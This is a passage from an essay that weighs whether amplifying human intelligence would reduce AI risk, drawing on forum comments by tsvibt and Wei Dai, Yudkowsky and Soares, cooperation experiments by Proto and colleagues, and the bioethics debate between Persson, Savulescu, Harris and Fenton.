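The first adopters of amplification might also be unusually willing to break rules. Someone who accepts an experimental implant, or a country that defies an international ban, may be just as relaxed about the risks of AI. If augmented people were then persecuted for being augmented, they might become more reckless. They could also form a close community that shared the same mistakes and persuaded everyone else to trust it. The argument is plausible for adults who choose an implant but weaker for children, who did not choose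 amplification and often disagree with their parents.

tsvibt has a general answer to such objections. If society turns added ability into harm, something is badly wrong with society, and working out how to repair it is another problem that needs intelligence. There is some truth in this, but it would justify amplification whatever the evidence said. A patient who reacts badly to a drug may well need a doctor's help, though not more of the same drug.

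### Millions of clever people who work on something else

tsvibt expects cleverer AI researchers to see the danger in their own work. People who understand exponential growth become frightened by an epidemic after the first thousand cases, and an engineer who understood AGI as vividly might be just as frightened of building it. If most of the obviously ablest people then refused to build it, the rest would find it harder to feel comfortable continuing.

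Wei Dai's observation that very few highly intelligent people work on AI risk suggests the opposite. In a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Dai estimates that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145 and names the mathematician Terence Tao as one of the many who do other work. Ten years ago, one could have assumed that they had never thought about AI, but Dai now concludes that strategic competence, roughly the ability to recognise what matters most and act on it, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, amplification would create more and harder problems for humanity while doing little to improve its strategy.

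Another commenter objected that the figure of 11 million assumes an average IQ of 100 worldwide, although test makers set that average in rich countries. With an average of 90, the figure falls to about a million. Dai's later estimates from AI models were mostly between 5 and 8 million. The exact number hardly matters, because even 10,000 people would be only 1% of a million.

tsvibt called the question a good one and was still thinking it over, but expected to conclude that amplification remains very valuable. The answer also gives more weight to other traits, which parents or genetic methods might influence, and to the intellectual surroundings in which augmented children would grow up.

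Dai's figures show that high intelligence is not enough to make someone work on AI risk, but it could still make a large difference. Suppose one in 10,000 people with an IQ above 145 works on AI risk, compared with one in 10 million of everyone else. The first group would then be a thousand times as likely to do this work, yet 99.99% of them would still be doing something else. A more useful figure would be the ratio of very intelligent people working on AI risk to those helping to build AGI. If amplification increased both groups by the same factor, that ratio would not change.

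Many of the millions of people Dai refers to may also have considered the danger and decided that it is small or that somebody else should deal with it. Dai counts that as a failure of judgement, but a sceptic about AI risk would not.

### Would they notice their own mistakes?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, hope that people far more capable than today's best thinkers would stop making some familiar mistakes. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their book about AI, they compare present researchers to alchemists, who could not tell the feeling of understanding gold from understanding it. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, so they think such skill is possible, though rare. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising, and might succeed whenever they expected to.

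The evidence from ordinary people is not encouraging. In a 2012 study of students, West, Meserve and Stanovich found that those with greater cognitive ability were no better at recognising their own biases, and if anything slightly worse. The study is weak evidence about people cleverer than anyone now alive, and Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the improvement begins only at that level. But that reply would be almost impossible to test before somebody has created such people.

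Von Neumann is also an awkward standard of intelligence for anyone worried about catastrophe, because he supported a pre-emptive attack on the Soviet Union. More intelligence might have changed his mind or given him better arguments for attacking.

Besides intelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares want people who are visibly altruistic from the start, slow enhancement and a well-designed institution, and they call worries about a power grab "entirely reasonable". Their proposal is closer to concentrated access than to tsvibt's plan, because somebody would have to choose the team. They also think the team would need years or decades, so governments would have to shut down the AI companies first.

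### Cooperation games

Some experiments have measured how intelligence affects behaviour towards others. The best known use a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate, and each can gain by betraying the other. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 4 points, mutual betrayal gives each 2, and a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 1. If each round has a 75% chance of being followed by another, a match lasts four rounds on average. Against a partner who cooperates until betrayed, steady cooperation earns 16 points on average and steady betrayal earns 11.

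Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave people a puzzle test, sorted them into higher- and lower-scoring groups, and had them play repeated games within their own group, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. Intelligence had a large effect in the long run, mainly where players had to give up an immediate gain to avoid a later loss. An earlier version of the study, *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2014), reports that both groups began with similar rates of cooperation. The higher-scoring groups then rose to almost full cooperation, while cooperation in the lower-scoring groups declined. The difference disappeared when the chance of another round was lower.

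Proto and colleagues also sorted people by personality. Conscientiousness and agreeableness affected behavior at first, but the effect did not last. Marginal Revolution's *Intelligence predicts cooperativeness better than conscientiousness does* (2019), a blog post about the study, suggests that agreeable people start out more cooperative but lack the strategic ability and consistency of people with higher IQs. This supports Harris's view that better thinking can improve conduct without better motives.

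Other studies have also linked intelligence to cooperation. In 2008, the economist Garett Jones compared prisoner's dilemma experiments at different American universities and found that students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average SAT score. Universities differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that assigns people to groups by intelligence.

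In a 2022 follow-up, Proto and colleagues mixed people of higher and lower intelligence. The mixed groups cooperated more overall than separate ones, and the lower-scoring players did better than they had among themselves. But the higher-scoring players earned less than in their own groups and used harsher strategies. If augmented people also did better among themselves, they would have a reason to keep apart and form the close community that tsvibt fears in the second essay.

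These results concern small sums of money and ordinary differences in ability. They also show that smarter players cooperate when they benefit from it over many rounds, which doesn't mean they care about strangers. There would be no further rounds after a catastrophe, so the incentive that made the players cooperate would be missing when it mattered most. Cooperation can also help a group harm other people. Thousands of scientists and engineers cooperated extremely well to build the atomic bomb.

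### Facts and values

Better evidence could narrow some of these disagreements, while others would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts.

| Question | Kind | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Can defenders keep up with attackers? | Fact | The time and skill needed for new weapons and for the defences against them |
| Would augmented people speed up AI development more than AI safety? | Fact | The careers of the ablest graduates, and what each field gains from hiring one |
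| Do more intelligent people judge large risks better? | Mostly fact | Their past forecasts, compared with what happened |
| How much risk to humanity's survival is a better life worth? | Value | None could settle it |
| May a state make moral enhancement compulsory? | Value | Its safety and effectiveness matter but do not decide it |
| Who should get amplification first? | Both | How well different ways of sharing it prevent abuse |

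The fourth question underlies Fenton's dispute with Persson and Savulescu. Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2008 that it would be "almost crazy" to accept a 1% chance of losing everything for a 2% chance of a small gain, and they thought faster science offered comfortable people a similar bargain. Fenton objects that the gains would be large for anyone who is ill, disabled or facing crop failure, and is right on that factual point. But Persson and Savulescu also thought human survival might be a reason to refuse the bargain even if the expected benefits exceeded the expected harms, and no estimate of the benefits can refute that.

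Persson and Savulescu also disagree with Harris about compulsory moral enhancement. Harris values the freedom to do wrong so highly that he says he would not want to give it up even to survive, though he admits he might lack the courage when the time came. Persson and Savulescu reply that a person who reliably does right for good reasons is no less free than one who sometimes fails. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they also defend an imaginary "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents the most atrocious ones. They argue that it would leave people with extensive freedom, and that protecting the victims justifies taking away the rest.
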